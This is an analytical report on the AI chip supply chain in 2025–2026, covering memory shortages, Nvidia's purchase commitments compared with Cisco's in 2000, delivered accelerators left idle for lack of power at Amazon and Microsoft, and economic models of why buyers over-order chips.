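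AI systems also need a great deal of ordinary DRAM. At launch, Nvidia specified 20.7 terabytes of HBM for a rack of 72 Vera Rubin accelerators, plus 54 terabytes of the low-power DRAM used in laptops and phones for the rack's central processors. The equivalent Blackwell Ultra rack has as much HBM but only about 17 terabytes of low-power DRAM. At Micron's ratio, the HBM in a Vera Rubin rack uses as much silicon as 62 terabytes of standard memory, so the rack's two kinds of memory take up similar amounts of the world's DRAM production capacity. This helps explain why memory dominated Nvidia's orders in the months before Vera Rubin went on sale.

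When advanced packaging was the main limit, TSMC could not free up capacity by displacing less urgent work, because AI chips already took nearly all of its CoWoS packaging output. TSMC has more flexibility in making the processors themselves. AI chips share its advanced wafer lines with phone and PC processors, and it can shift some of that capacity when an AI customer will pay for it. Nvidia announced in November that it was working with Amkor and SPIL to add packaging capacity.

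Substrates are the small, dense circuit boards under the package that carry power and signals between it and the rest of the server. Almost all of the film used for their insulating layers comes from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. Larger accelerators need larger substrates with more layers, and larger substrates are more likely to contain a defect. A factory may therefore get fewer usable substrates from the same area of material.

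### How little memory the makers have left

By late 2025, the shortage had reached the memory makers' own stocks. Reuters, citing TrendForce, reported in December 2025 that DRAM suppliers had held 13 to 17 weeks of inventory in late 2024, three to eight weeks in July 2025, and two to four weeks in October. A maker with two weeks of inventory ships chips almost as soon as they pass testing and has none to spare for a customer who needs more.

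Nvidia, by contrast, held 43 days of raw materials in July 2026, and much of that was probably memory. The dates and definitions differ, so this is only a loose comparison, but it is consistent with the industry's memory stocks having moved from the companies that make memory to the companies most afraid of running out of it.

Buyers could not count on 2026 production either. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make the following year. In December, Micron said it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 output of HBM, and that it could supply several important customers with only half to two-thirds of the memory they wanted. A chip designer that had not signed a contract by then depended on a competitor giving up some of its supply.

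### Why new capacity takes years

To expand, a memory maker must first put up a building with very clean air, steady power and almost no vibration. Then it has to order, install and adjust hundreds of machines, some of which have long waiting lists. It then runs test wafers until enough of the chips work, and customers check the results before they buy. Micron broke ground on a new factory in Idaho in September 2022 and, in late 2025, expected its first wafers in mid-2027, almost five years after construction began. This delay is extreme because Micron slowed its spending when memory prices collapsed in 2023. TrendForce has estimated that even in a working factory, HBM takes more than two quarters to go from the first production step to the packaged stack.

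Expanding an existing site is quicker. Under an agreement Nvidia announced in November 2026, the Taiwanese company Kinsus will expand a campus it already has, increasing its capacity for Nvidia's substrates to more than three and a half times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the full addition planned for the third quarter of 2028. The wait from announcement to full capacity is therefore 20 to 22 months in a favourable case, with a committed customer and a site ready.

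Memory makers are also slower to build because they fear another glut like the one of 2023, and a factory that opens in 2028 has to earn back its cost in the 2030s. A customer who signs a contract for several years, as Nvidia has, takes on part of that risk. For memory makers, this is much of the point of Nvidia's commitments, since a binding order is better security for a new production line than a forecast.

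### The $100 billion gap

In August 2026, Kress told analysts that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but that the company had only enough supply to grow by about 70%. She expected supply to "remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal year 2028", which ends in January 2028. When an analyst asked how large sales would be without the constraint, Huang said only that they would be "a lot higher".

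The roughly $100 billion that Martin reported in September is consistent with those growth rates. Applying the missing 30 percentage points to fiscal 2027 revenue of about $424 billion gives $127 billion. The same calculation in August, when the outlook for the rest of the year was lower, would have given around $120 billion.

Other figures from Nvidia can be used to convert the gap into a number of GPUs. The company estimates that one generation of hardware at the Ohio campus would include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including its share of processors, networking and racks. At those prices, $100 billion would buy between 750,000 and a million GPUs. They would need about 2.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, based on Nvidia's figure of $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt for Vera Rubin.

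Customers may not have bought all of this. The doubling comes from their forecasts, which are easier to revise than orders, and customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. Some customers also lack sites for the chips. Huang said on the same call that buyers must now secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. If a forecast for 2027 includes chips for a data centre without a grid connection, those chips add to the measured gap, but supplying them would not increase the computing power in use.

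Shilov reports that Nvidia raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 in November and that rising costs had led it to revise its prices. A higher forecast can mean more chips, higher prices or both, so it doesn't show that the physical gap had narrowed.

### The comparison with Cisco

Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, has compared Nvidia's commitments with those of Cisco in 2000 and 2001. Cisco made the routers and switches that carry internet traffic, and for a few weeks in 2000 it was the most valuable company in the world. The argument runs in four steps:

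1. Nvidia has committed itself to buying parts years ahead.
2. It cannot know what demand will be when they arrive.
3. It has little freedom to cancel if demand disappoints.
4. The parts will then arrive anyway, and Nvidia will have to write them down, as Cisco did.

Cisco's case does follow this pattern. Parts for networking equipment were scarce in 2000, so the company built up its stock of components with long lead times and signed longer contracts with suppliers. Its inventory grew from $1.2 billion in July 2000 to $2.5 billion in January 2001. Then orders collapsed, and revenue fell by 30% in one quarter, from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion. In the quarter ending in April 2001, Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, equal to almost half of that quarter's revenue. It later recovered several hundred million dollars by using or selling some of the parts.

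Nobody disputes that Nvidia's commitments are long. Asked about them in August, Kress said that the largest amounts fall in the first three years and that Nvidia needs the commitments to build Vera Rubin and later products. The payment schedule supports her statement about timing, with 96% of the July total due by January 2029. But three years is still long enough for Burry's concern to apply, since Cisco's downturn took about six months.

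The main disagreement is over demand. Nvidia can point to purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major cloud company, and to Amazon's plan to install two million more of its GPUs by mid-2028, which covers much of the same period as the supply commitments. But Cisco's sales and order book gave little warning that demand would fall. In the quarter ending in October 2000, its revenue was 66% higher than a year earlier. Many of its customers were young telecoms companies that relied on borrowed money, some of it lent by Cisco itself, and they stopped buying when the lending stopped.

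Nvidia's largest customers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are much stronger than that because they can pay for chips out of profits from other businesses. Demand is weaker among the AI developers that Nvidia is helping to finance, which are involved in a quarter of its business next year. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but said that these companies have proven technology and fast-growing usage, and that Nvidia's hardware could serve other customers instead. Redirecting the hardware would work if a single developer got into trouble, but it would help much less in a general fall in demand for AI computing, when all the developers would have spare capacity.

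Nvidia has warned in its annual reports for years that it places some non-cancellable orders well before it knows demand, but it also says there that some agreements let it cancel, reschedule or change its requirements before it places a firm order. How much of the $390 billion can still be cancelled is not public, and this is probably the most important missing fact in the debate. The memory contracts are likely to be harder to cancel, since suppliers wanted them as security for new factories.

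Nvidia has already been through smaller versions of what Burry describes. In the summer of 2022, after a boom in graphics cards ended, it took charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory and related purchase obligations, and its gross margin for the quarter fell to 43.5%. The H20 charge of April 2025 included at least $2.2 billion for goods that had not yet arrived. In both cases, a sudden change in demand turned commitments into losses, but only on certain products, and total sales soon recovered.

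The severity of a general downturn would depend heavily on its timing. The following calculations assume that Nvidia's October commitments fall due on a schedule similar to July's, which leaves about $378 billion of supply arriving by January 2029. They also assume that all of this supply ends up in cost of sales and that those costs fall in proportion to demand.

| Invented scenario | Supply used by January 2029 | Left over |
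|---|---|---|
| Sales grow 70% in fiscal 2028, then stay level | $433 billion | none |
| Sales grow 70% in fiscal 2028, then drop by 30% | $374 billion | $4 billion |
| Sales drop by 30% in February 2027 and stay there | $244 billion | $134 billion |

A fall in sales as deep as Cisco's would hardly matter if it came after another year of growth. If it came in early 2027, the surplus would equal about two quarters of gross profit at the reduced sales level. Nvidia would survive that, but the loss would be far larger than any previous inventory write-down in the chip industry. Its exposure also grew quickly during 2026. Selling at slightly less than its October pace would have been enough to use up the orders it had placed by July, but to use up those it had placed by October, its cost of sales has to average about 44% above that pace.

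The table probably overstates the loss in the worst case. Nvidia could renegotiate, delay deliveries or resell parts, as Cisco did. Ordinary DRAM is standard and has many possible buyers. HBM is harder to sell because each generation fits only certain accelerators, and the companies that make those would be in trouble at the same time. Prices would also fall, so Nvidia might be paying 2026 prices for memory that its competitors could buy for much less. That would reduce its margins even if it used every chip.

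Tom's Hardware reported in November that Huang had begun to question whether Nvidia's buying strategy was sustainable before he left as chief executive. In its November results, the company named Kress, who had defended the commitments to analysts, as interim chief executive.

Burry's comparison is most convincing as a description of how a loss would happen. It is little help in estimating how likely a loss is, because a company that had judged demand correctly would have the same long contracts and limited cancellation rights.

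### Whether advance buying deepens the shortage for rivals

Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's buying "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and other contractors. This is clearly at least partly true while the number of factories is fixed, but advance buying can have two different effects.

Signing early for scarce memory only changes who gets it, unless the buyer stores some of it, which makes the shortage worse for everybody. Suppose suppliers can make 100 units of HBM a quarter, and Nvidia and its rivals want 60 each. If the suppliers ration them equally, both sides get 50. If Nvidia signs early for 70, its rivals get 30. If Nvidia then builds accelerators with all 70, the world still gets 100 units' worth of accelerators, but more of them are Nvidia's. If it uses 60 and stores 10 as insurance, the world gets only 90 units' worth that quarter.

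So far, storage has probably been the smaller effect. Between January and July 2026, Nvidia added at most $5 billion to $6 billion of raw materials as insurance, or at most about an eighth of the $44.5 billion it had cost to make the products it sold. The second half of fiscal 2027 could be different, because deliveries may exceed use by $26 billion, a much larger share of sales. If most of that excess is memory in a warehouse, Nvidia's caution will have reduced the number of accelerators that the industry could build that winter.

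The largest rivals can protect themselves in the same way. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, told investors in March 2026 that it had secured the advanced wafers, HBM and substrates it needed through 2028. In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that mentioned up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, a very large share of world production. A letter of intent is far weaker than an order, however. Companies without the money or volume to sign such agreements are in a worse position, and so are buyers outside AI. Nvidia reported in August that high memory prices had slowed sales of consumer PCs.

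Advance orders can relieve the shortage over time because they pay for factories that suppliers would otherwise hesitate to build. Who benefits depends on the contract. Kinsus will dedicate its new substrate capacity to Nvidia, so rivals gain only if Nvidia buys fewer substrates from other suppliers. A new DRAM factory can serve any customer once its first contracts end. But none of the large capacity additions companies have announced will help a rival that needs memory in early 2027, when Nvidia's orders for the year will already be in place.

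Some of those rivals are also Nvidia's customers. An analyst pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic, which Nvidia has helped finance, are designing their own chips. Nearly all large accelerators use HBM, and if these chips do too, the two companies will be competing with Nvidia for memory while waiting for the accelerators they have ordered from it.

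## Chips delivered but not yet running

An accelerator may sit idle for months after the server builder ships it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Rapid sales growth can explain the remaining 4 to 8 million without a glut, because as long as sales grow this fast, a large share of all chips sold will be recent purchases still waiting to be installed.

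### Why a paid-for accelerator sits idle

Gamble points out in *Stop talking just about GPUs* that chips are among the last things to go into a data centre. Before the chips can be used, the owner needs land, permits, a grid connection, a building, and power and cooling equipment. The first two steps usually overlap.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Securing power, including large transformers | 2–3 years or longer |
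| Constructing the first building | 1–2½ years |
| Fitting out the halls and configuring them for a customer | up to several months |
| Installing, connecting and testing delivered racks | a few weeks to 3 months |

The construction times come from cases the technology writer Ed Zitron collected in May 2026 for *Where Are All The Data Centers?*, in his newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*. A one-megawatt facility in North Carolina took 11 months from ground-breaking to opening. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are much larger. Microsoft broke ground on the one near Atlanta in July 2024 and launched it 16 months later, with some buildings unfinished. It began the Wisconsin site in September 2023 and was still starting up equipment there 31 months later, in April 2026.

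Large campuses open in phases, so "operational" can be misleading. When Amazon called its Indiana campus fully operational in October 2025, seven of the 30 planned buildings were running.

Even in a finished building with power, a new rack needs work before it can run. Nvidia's current racks each draw around 135 kilowatts and rely on liquid cooling, so technicians have to connect them to the coolant pipes and check for leaks. They also run optical cables between racks and then test the machines under full load to find faulty chips and connections. A training cluster takes longer than a set of separate servers because thousands of chips have to work together. According to Epoch AI, the neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that first revenue came about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks".

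Longer waits usually start with the building or the power supply. Suppose a buyer orders racks nine months before its hall is due to open, because delivery takes nine months. If a transformer arrives five months late, the racks sit idle for five months before anyone can begin testing them. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”*, a Wallstreetcn article by 龙, cites the research firm Bernstein making the same point about Amazon, that power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and chips follow separate schedules and are rarely all ready on time.

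Sometimes the building is ready before the equipment. Zitron reported in May that a third building on the campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was complete but had barely any equipment inside.

### How many chips should be waiting

The expected share of idle chips follows from two numbers: how fast the total sold is growing and how long installation takes. Suppose the total doubles every D months, and each chip starts work L months after its sale. The chips running today are then the ones that had been sold L months ago. Since the total has grown by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime, the running share is 2^(−L/D), and

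share waiting = 1 − 2^(−L/D)

| Time from sale to use | Total doubles every 7 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 months | 26% | 16% | 8% |
| 6 months | 45% | 29% | 16% |
| 12 months | 70% | 50% | 29% |

In the first column, a quarter of all the chips ever sold are idle because they were sold in the last three months and have not yet been installed. The model includes no hoarding or lack of customers. The idle share would fall if sales growth slowed, even if installation took just as long.

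Doubling every seven months is slightly faster than the tripling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Epoch AI arrives at 16 million running chips by assuming a lag of one quarter, which leaves 20% waiting, and at 12 million by assuming two quarters, which leaves 40%. These shares are lower than the formula's 26% and 45% because Epoch AI treated all the chips it estimates were sold by the earlier date as running, instead of assuming smooth growth.

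Its totals were about 12 million at the end of June 2025, 16 million at the end of September and 20 million at the end of December. The last quarter's increase was therefore 25%, less than the roughly 35% a quarter needed to double every seven months. Rounding also affects the result, since true figures of 15.6 and 20.4 million would round to the same September and December totals but leave 24% of chips waiting, the same share the formula gives for a stock that triples in a year.

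The choice of lag affects the estimate much more than any of this. Assuming two quarters instead of one doubles the estimated number of idle chips, and nobody has measured the average lag across the industry. CoreWeave's figure of three months is probably too short, partly because renting out accelerators is its whole business, so it has more practice than most at installing them. It also counts from delivery, whereas Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may book the revenue earlier, when it sells to a server maker. The sale dates are approximate too, since Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices to get the number of Nvidia chips, then spreads that number over calendar quarters that don't match Nvidia's.

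Assuming that every chip takes the same time to install, by contrast, overstates the idle share. If half of all chips take one month and the other half take eleven, the average is still six months, but 38% are waiting, compared with 45% if every chip takes six months. A few very late sites therefore raise the idle share less than their effect on the average lag would suggest.

### Microsoft's chips without power

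The best-known evidence of idle chips comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on the Bg2 podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft may have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Benzinga reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared with him, according to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*.

Nadella didn't say how many chips he meant or how long they had been waiting, but he did give a cause. In MENA Tech's *Power, not chips, is the biggest obstacle for AI, says Microsoft chief*, he describes Microsoft's biggest problem as "not a compute glut, but it's power", and specifically as finishing construction fast enough close to a power supply. A cloud company has an obvious interest in attributing any limit on its growth to supply rather than demand. But it gains little from admitting that it has paid for equipment it cannot use,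 so the claim that idle chips exist is more believable than any particular guess at their number.

### Nvidia racks in Amazon's warehouses

Much better figures exist for Amazon. In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails about a process called Early Rack Receipt, under which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, takes ownership of racks before a data centre is ready for them. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) recounts that AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth a month after that. It was storing them in "intermediary" warehouses because some sites in the United States lacked the power to run them, though these sites reportedly had space for more racks.

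Amazon's spokesperson replied that the company normally keeps hardware near a site until power is available, and called this "best business practice". But in the emails, at least one AWS team complained that it had no clear forecast of when the racks would go into data centres.

Epoch AI cites prices of $3 million to $4 million for a GB300 rack, which holds 72 GPUs. At those prices, $3 billion buys 750 to 1,000 racks, or 54,000 to 72,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would need 100 to 135 megawatts. To keep up with deliveries, Amazon would have to power up the equivalent of one Abilene building (about 103 megawatts) every month.

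The $3 billion is a monthly inflow, and the emails as reported include no figure for racks leaving the warehouses. If every rack stays for three months, the warehouses hold about $9 billion worth, and if every rack stays for six months, they hold about $18 billion worth. Amazon would have received about $11 billion worth from the start of August to the end of October. Even if none had left, the warehouses would hold 200,000 to 260,000 GPUs, or 500,000 to 660,000 H100 equivalents.

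Amazon's stored racks are a lot of hardware for one company, but only a small share of what was waiting worldwide. If the world's total kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, it had reached about 50 million H100 equivalents by then. With a three-month lag between delivery and use, about 12 million of those would have been waiting, and Amazon's racks would account for about 5% of them.

Amazon was also installing chips quickly. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, roughly 6,200 a day, the most GPUs that could have been in warehouses in October would have taken 32 to 43 days to install. The comparison favours Amazon, because Jassy's count presumably includes its own Trainium chips, which are less powerful than Nvidia's.

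Power is likely to stay the constraint for some time. The research company Cleanview counts 13.9 gigawatts of Amazon data centres in operation in the United States and another 44 gigawatts in development. Plumbers and electricians are scarce, so in west Texas Amazon is paying for housing to let construction workers live on site for two or three years. An internal Amazon dashboard named "Secured Power at Risk" tracks, among other things, grid agreements under which the company could lose its allotted power if a project misses a deadline.

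### Idle equipment in company accounts

Hyperscalers' financial reports should in principle show how much unused equipment they own. Amazon and Meta list "construction in progress" among their property and equipment, and Alphabet has a similar line for assets not yet in service. Microsoft's property and equipment table has traditionally had no such line, so Nadella's remark is hard to check against the company's accounts.

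Where the line exists, it sets only a loose upper limit on the value of idle chips, because it also covers half-built halls, generators and cooling plant, and at Amazon it includes unfinished warehouses for the shopping business. Companies start to depreciate equipment when it is ready for use, so if spending runs far ahead of depreciation, a lot of equipment may not be running yet. But the same gap opens whenever a company increases its spending, even if every new chip is in use on the day it arrives.

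Amazon's capital spending was $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). The roughly $8 billion of racks that Amazon expected under Early Rack Receipt in August and September equals about a tenth of that.

Early Rack Receipt also changes whose accounts the racks appear in. Amazon used to pay only once equipment was in the data centre, and its suppliers carried the cost until then. A rack waiting for a transformer would therefore have counted as a supplier's inventory in 2024 and as Amazon's equipment in 2026, so some of the apparent growth in Amazon's idle stock is a change of owner. Amazon also pays earlier, which has contributed to its negative free cash flow. D'Innocenzio gives an outflow of $42.4 billion for the year to September.

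Chips can also leave a company's accounts while it continues to use them. According to 龙, the Financial Times reported in October that Amazon wanted to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to a company owned by outside investors and rent them back. That could reduce Amazon's equipment figures without any chips being moved.

### Ed Zitron's larger estimates

Zitron believes the idle stock is far larger than any company has admitted. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, September 2026), he attributed Nvidia's revenue growth almost entirely to speculative purchases by cloud companies that "take years to install its GPUs". He thinks most of the GPUs are now in storage. His May article suggested that millions of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs may be in warehouses, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Where Are All The Data Centers?*.

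In May he checked each of Microsoft's announced sites for finished buildings, using permits, local news and satellite images. He found about 342 megawatts at the two Fairwater sites and almost nothing finished elsewhere, while Microsoft claimed to have added around two gigawatts in six months. In August, he and the Guardian reported from internal documents that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips, which he calculated needed 1.993 gigawatts. Bloomberg similarly reported in September that about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were for AI-specific chips.

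The last two figures support part of his case. Microsoft's statements about new gigawatts evidently covered ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, though many readers would have assumed they covered only AI. But the figures also show that the search for buildings missed a lot of capacity. Microsoft had little AI hardware by today's standards before 2023; SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* puts the company's first major training cluster at about 25,000 chips. Most of the two gigawatts must therefore have been added since then, and that is several times what Zitron found at the new sites. The capacity he didn't find could be in older buildings, in halls that Microsoft leases, or at companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle, from which SemiAnalysis says Microsoft has contracted billions of dollars of capacity. Zitron acknowledged the last two possibilities in May but doubted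 that they could explain the difference.

One of his calculations also contains a large error. He calculated that 2.96 gigawatts would power about 284,600 H100s, or 10.4 kilowatts each, but that is the power draw of a server with eight H100s. The correct figure is about 2.3 million GPUs, which happens to be close to the number in the documents he reported on three months later.

Microsoft rejected the Guardian's estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*. Microsoft doesn't publish its own number. Outside counts of construction also disagree widely. The research company Sightline Climate found that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis, which sells a database based on satellite images, says the two largest hyperscalers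 alone exceed 5 gigawatts.

Zitron reports that most of the 2.2 million chips Microsoft was running were H100s and H200s. According to Epoch AI, the newer Blackwell chips had made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue as early as spring 2025. Microsoft's older mix of chips would fit a long delay in getting new ones into service. But Zitron could not establish whether the data included the chips reserved for OpenAI. OpenAI uses the Fairwater sites, which Microsoft planned around Blackwell, so leaving out its chips would make the fleet look older than it is.

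The claim that installation takes years can't be true in general, although two-year delays may occur at particular sites. According to the formula, if two years were the usual delay and the stock doubled every seven months, only 9% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have been running, or about 1.9 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, based on the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million.

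The claim about millions of idle Blackwells is more plausible. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, so Epoch AI's 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents waiting at the end of 2025 correspond to 1.6 to 3.2 million Blackwells, though some of that total would be Google's and Amazon's chips. Zitron could be roughly right about how many chips were not running but wrong about why. Most would have been in transit, in half-finished halls or in testing, as one would expect a few months after their sale.

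### Telling a long queue from a lack of demand

Idle chips can pile up because their owner lacks power or because it lacks customers, and the two cases look the same until the power comes on. If the chips were only waiting for power, they go into use as soon as they pass their tests, at a price that covers their cost. If demand is lacking, they stay idle after installation, or their owners leave powered halls empty and postpone deliveries. The most useful statistic would be the share of powered and tested accelerators that have no work, but no company publishes it.

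Company reports up to October 2026 mostly suggested that customers were waiting for capacity. Jassy said that customers were "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that he had earlier said capacity was booked for the rest of the year and most of 2027. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales had grown by 39.3% in a year, their fastest growth in almost five years. Customers may have promised to pay for more capacity than they will use. The sales figure is better evidence because it covers services that AWS has delivered, though it includes ordinary cloud computing.

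Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* cites the property firm JLL, which found that only 1% of North American data centre space was vacant in the first half of 2026, for the third year in a row. JLL also counted a record 25 gigawatts of newly taken space in those six months. That is twice what Sightline expected to open in the United States in the whole year, so much of it must be leases on buildings that don't exist yet. The vacancy rate is more relevant here because it suggests that finished space was not standing empty, although a leased hall can still be full of idle machines.

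Rents for running machines were also high, and idle racks cannot lower rents until they start running. 龙 reports that a B200 rented for an average of $6.01 an hour in October, close to the March record and 40% above January's low.

In April, *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nvidia's researchers were short of chips. This is weaker evidence of scarcity than it sounds, because Nvidia earns money on every GPU it sells instead of keeping. But it shows that chips can be hard to get while millions of others have yet to be installed.

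The backlog of waiting chips could still turn into a glut if many were switched on at once. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, switching them all on at the end of 2025 would have raised the world's running capacity by a quarter assuming the shorter lag, or by two-thirds assuming the longer one. Customers who take all the new capacity at today's pace might not take that much at once, at least not at the same price. If several large power connections were completed within a few months, rents could therefore fall even while demand was growing. Falling rents like those reported in November 2026 don't by themselves show that demand has weakened; one would also need to know whether they fell because more chips had come online or because customers were using fewer.

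Waiting times would help show whether the queue is getting shorter. If a rack that arrives in January takes six months to start running and one that arrives in July takes three, construction is catching up, even if the total number of idle chips has risen along with sales. Amazon's forecasts, however, have become more pessimistic. In 2023, Prasad Kalyanaraman, the executive in charge of its AI infrastructure, reportedly told Jassy that AWS would no longer be short of capacity by 2027, but Amazon now expects demand to exceed its capacity in that year too.

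## Why buyers order more chips than they need now

Cloud companies have kept ordering accelerators while earlier deliveries sit idle for lack of power. Ordering extra can be sensible, because a company can usually use surplus chips later but may wait most of a year for more if it runs short. Buyers may also exaggerate their needs to get a larger share when a seller divides scarce chips in proportion to orders. Chips ordered as insurance end up in warehouses, but buyers may cancel exaggerated orders before the chips are built.

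### The newsvendor rule

A newspaper seller has to decide in the morning how many copies to buy. Each missing copy is a lost sale, and each copy left in the evening is wasted money. An accelerator buyer also has to order before it knows how many chips it will be able to use. If the shortage cost is the loss from lacking one chip and the surplus cost is the loss from having one too many, the buyer should order up to the point where

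chance of having enough = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Suppose being one chip short costs a buyer 4 and having one chip too many costs 1. If the buyer already has a 60% chance of having enough, one more chip has a 40% chance of preventing a shortage, which saves 1.6 on average, and a 60% chance of being surplus, which costs 0.6 on average, so it is worth ordering. When the chance of having enough reaches 80%, the expected saving and the expected cost are both 0.8, and the buyer should stop.

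If demand averages 100,000 chips with a standard deviation of 20,000 and follows a normal distribution, the 80% point is 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The buyer should order 100,000 + 0.84 × 20,000, or about 117,000 chips, including about 17,000 to guard against above-average demand.

| Surplus cost, if the shortage cost is 4 | Chance of having enough | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 124,000 |
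| 1 | 80% | 117,000 |
| 2 | 67% | 109,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 6 | 40% | 95,000 |

Once a spare chip costs more than a missing one, the buyer should order less than it expects to need.

### Long waits and rising prices

A buyer facing a longer lead time needs a larger buffer because it has to forecast further ahead. If each month's surprises are unrelated to the last month's, the forecast error grows with the square root of the wait, so a wait four times as long would double the standard deviation in the example to 40,000 and raise the order to about 134,000.

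Sellers can hold this safety stock for their customers. Martin quotes a systems integrator in September 2026 as saying that Dell and MSI needed 12 to 16 weeks to deliver, while Supermicro could ship certain models in two because it had taken the risk of bringing in stock. Customers who can count on fast delivery need little stock of their own.

Expected price rises are another reason to buy early. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), point out that buying early saves money whenever holding the goods costs less than the price difference. Nvidia told investors in August that price increases would take effect in the quarter beginning in February 2027. If the increase were 10%, a company borrowing at 15% a year could buy up to eight months early before interest used up the saving. One borrowing at 5% could buy up to two years early, although by then it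 would probably want a newer chip.

Lee and colleagues add that customers who have stocked up stop buying until they use up the surplus, so orders placed just before a price rise are a poor guide to later demand. Nvidia can't make many more chips at short notice, so a rush to order before the February price increase would increase its backlog more than its sales.

### What it costs to hold a chip

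Storing chips costs little compared with buying them. A rack worth $3 million to $4 million takes up about a square metre of floor, though it also needs security and insurance. Interest is a larger cost, especially for neoclouds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% in October. At that rate, holding a $40,000 accelerator for six months costs $3,000 in interest, compared with $1,000 for a company that borrows at 5%.

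Obsolescence is usually the largest cost of holding spare chips. Suppose an accelerator loses half its value with each new generation. If generations are two years apart, a $40,000 chip loses about $6,400 in six months of storage. If they are one year apart, as Nvidia's now are, it loses about $11,700, or 1.84 times as much. Raising the surplus cost in the newsvendor example from 1 to 1.84 cuts the order from 117,000 chips to about 110,000, which reduces the extra chips ordered as insurance by more than two-fifths.

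Obsolescence is worse for a buyer that is short of power. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra. Even if the real advantage were only threefold, a company with a new grid connection would get three times as much output from new racks as from the older ones in its warehouse. A power shortage can leave chips idle for so long that they are no longer worth installing.

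In 2026, however, rents for older accelerators rose even though better ones were coming, because customers would take whatever was available. Obsolescence therefore did little to discourage hoarding while chips were scarce. Holding surplus chips could cost much more if supply loosened, because many buyers would be trying to rent or sell theirs at once. The simple rule leaves out this risk because it uses a fixed surplus cost. The loss may not show up in company accounts either, because a stored chip that is not yet being depreciated can lose value for months with no regular charge against profit.

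A rough calculation with 2026 prices suggests that ordinary insurance justifies only a small surplus. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin hardware costs about $40 billion by Nvidia's figures. If its value halves every two years, holding it idle for six months costs $6.4 billion in depreciation, plus $1 billion in interest at 5% or $3 billion at 15%. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that a running gigawatt can earn about $40 billion a year on contracts of three to six months, or $20 billion in six months.

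Hardware in use also loses value and ties up money, so the shortage cost is that income minus the holding cost. Excluding power and staff, the shortage cost is $12.6 billion for the company that borrows at 5% and $10.6 billion for the one that pays 15%. Under the rule, the first company would order enough chips for a 63% chance of meeting its needs, and the second enough for a 53% chance. In the earlier example, those orders are 107,000 and 102,000 chips.

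Rental contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price, roughly the cost of holding the hardware. A cloud company that expects to rent out chips at those prices has almost no reason to keep spares. Frontier developers have a stronger reason, because a delayed model may cost them far more than the rent on the accelerators they were short of.

### The rationing game

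When a seller is short of chips and fills only half of each order, a customer that needs 20,000 chips has a reason to order 40,000. A companion paper by Lee and colleagues, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), models this as a game in which several identical buyers place orders before they know their own demand or the manufacturer's output. If total orders exceed output, each buyer receives a share in proportion to its order. The paper proves that in equilibrium, when no buyer can gain by changing only its own order, each buyer orders at least as much as the newsvendor rule recommends and normally more.

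In a hypothetical example, ten cloud companies need 20,000 chips each, but the maker can supply only 100,000 in total and divides them in proportion to orders. If every company orders what it needs, each gets 10,000. If one orders 40,000 instead, it gets about 18,000 and the others get about 9,000 each. If all of them order 40,000, each gets 10,000 again, but the maker's order book has doubled to 400,000. When supply later rises to 200,000, every company gets the 20,000 it needs and cancels the rest of its order, so half of the order book disappears even though no company's needs have changed.

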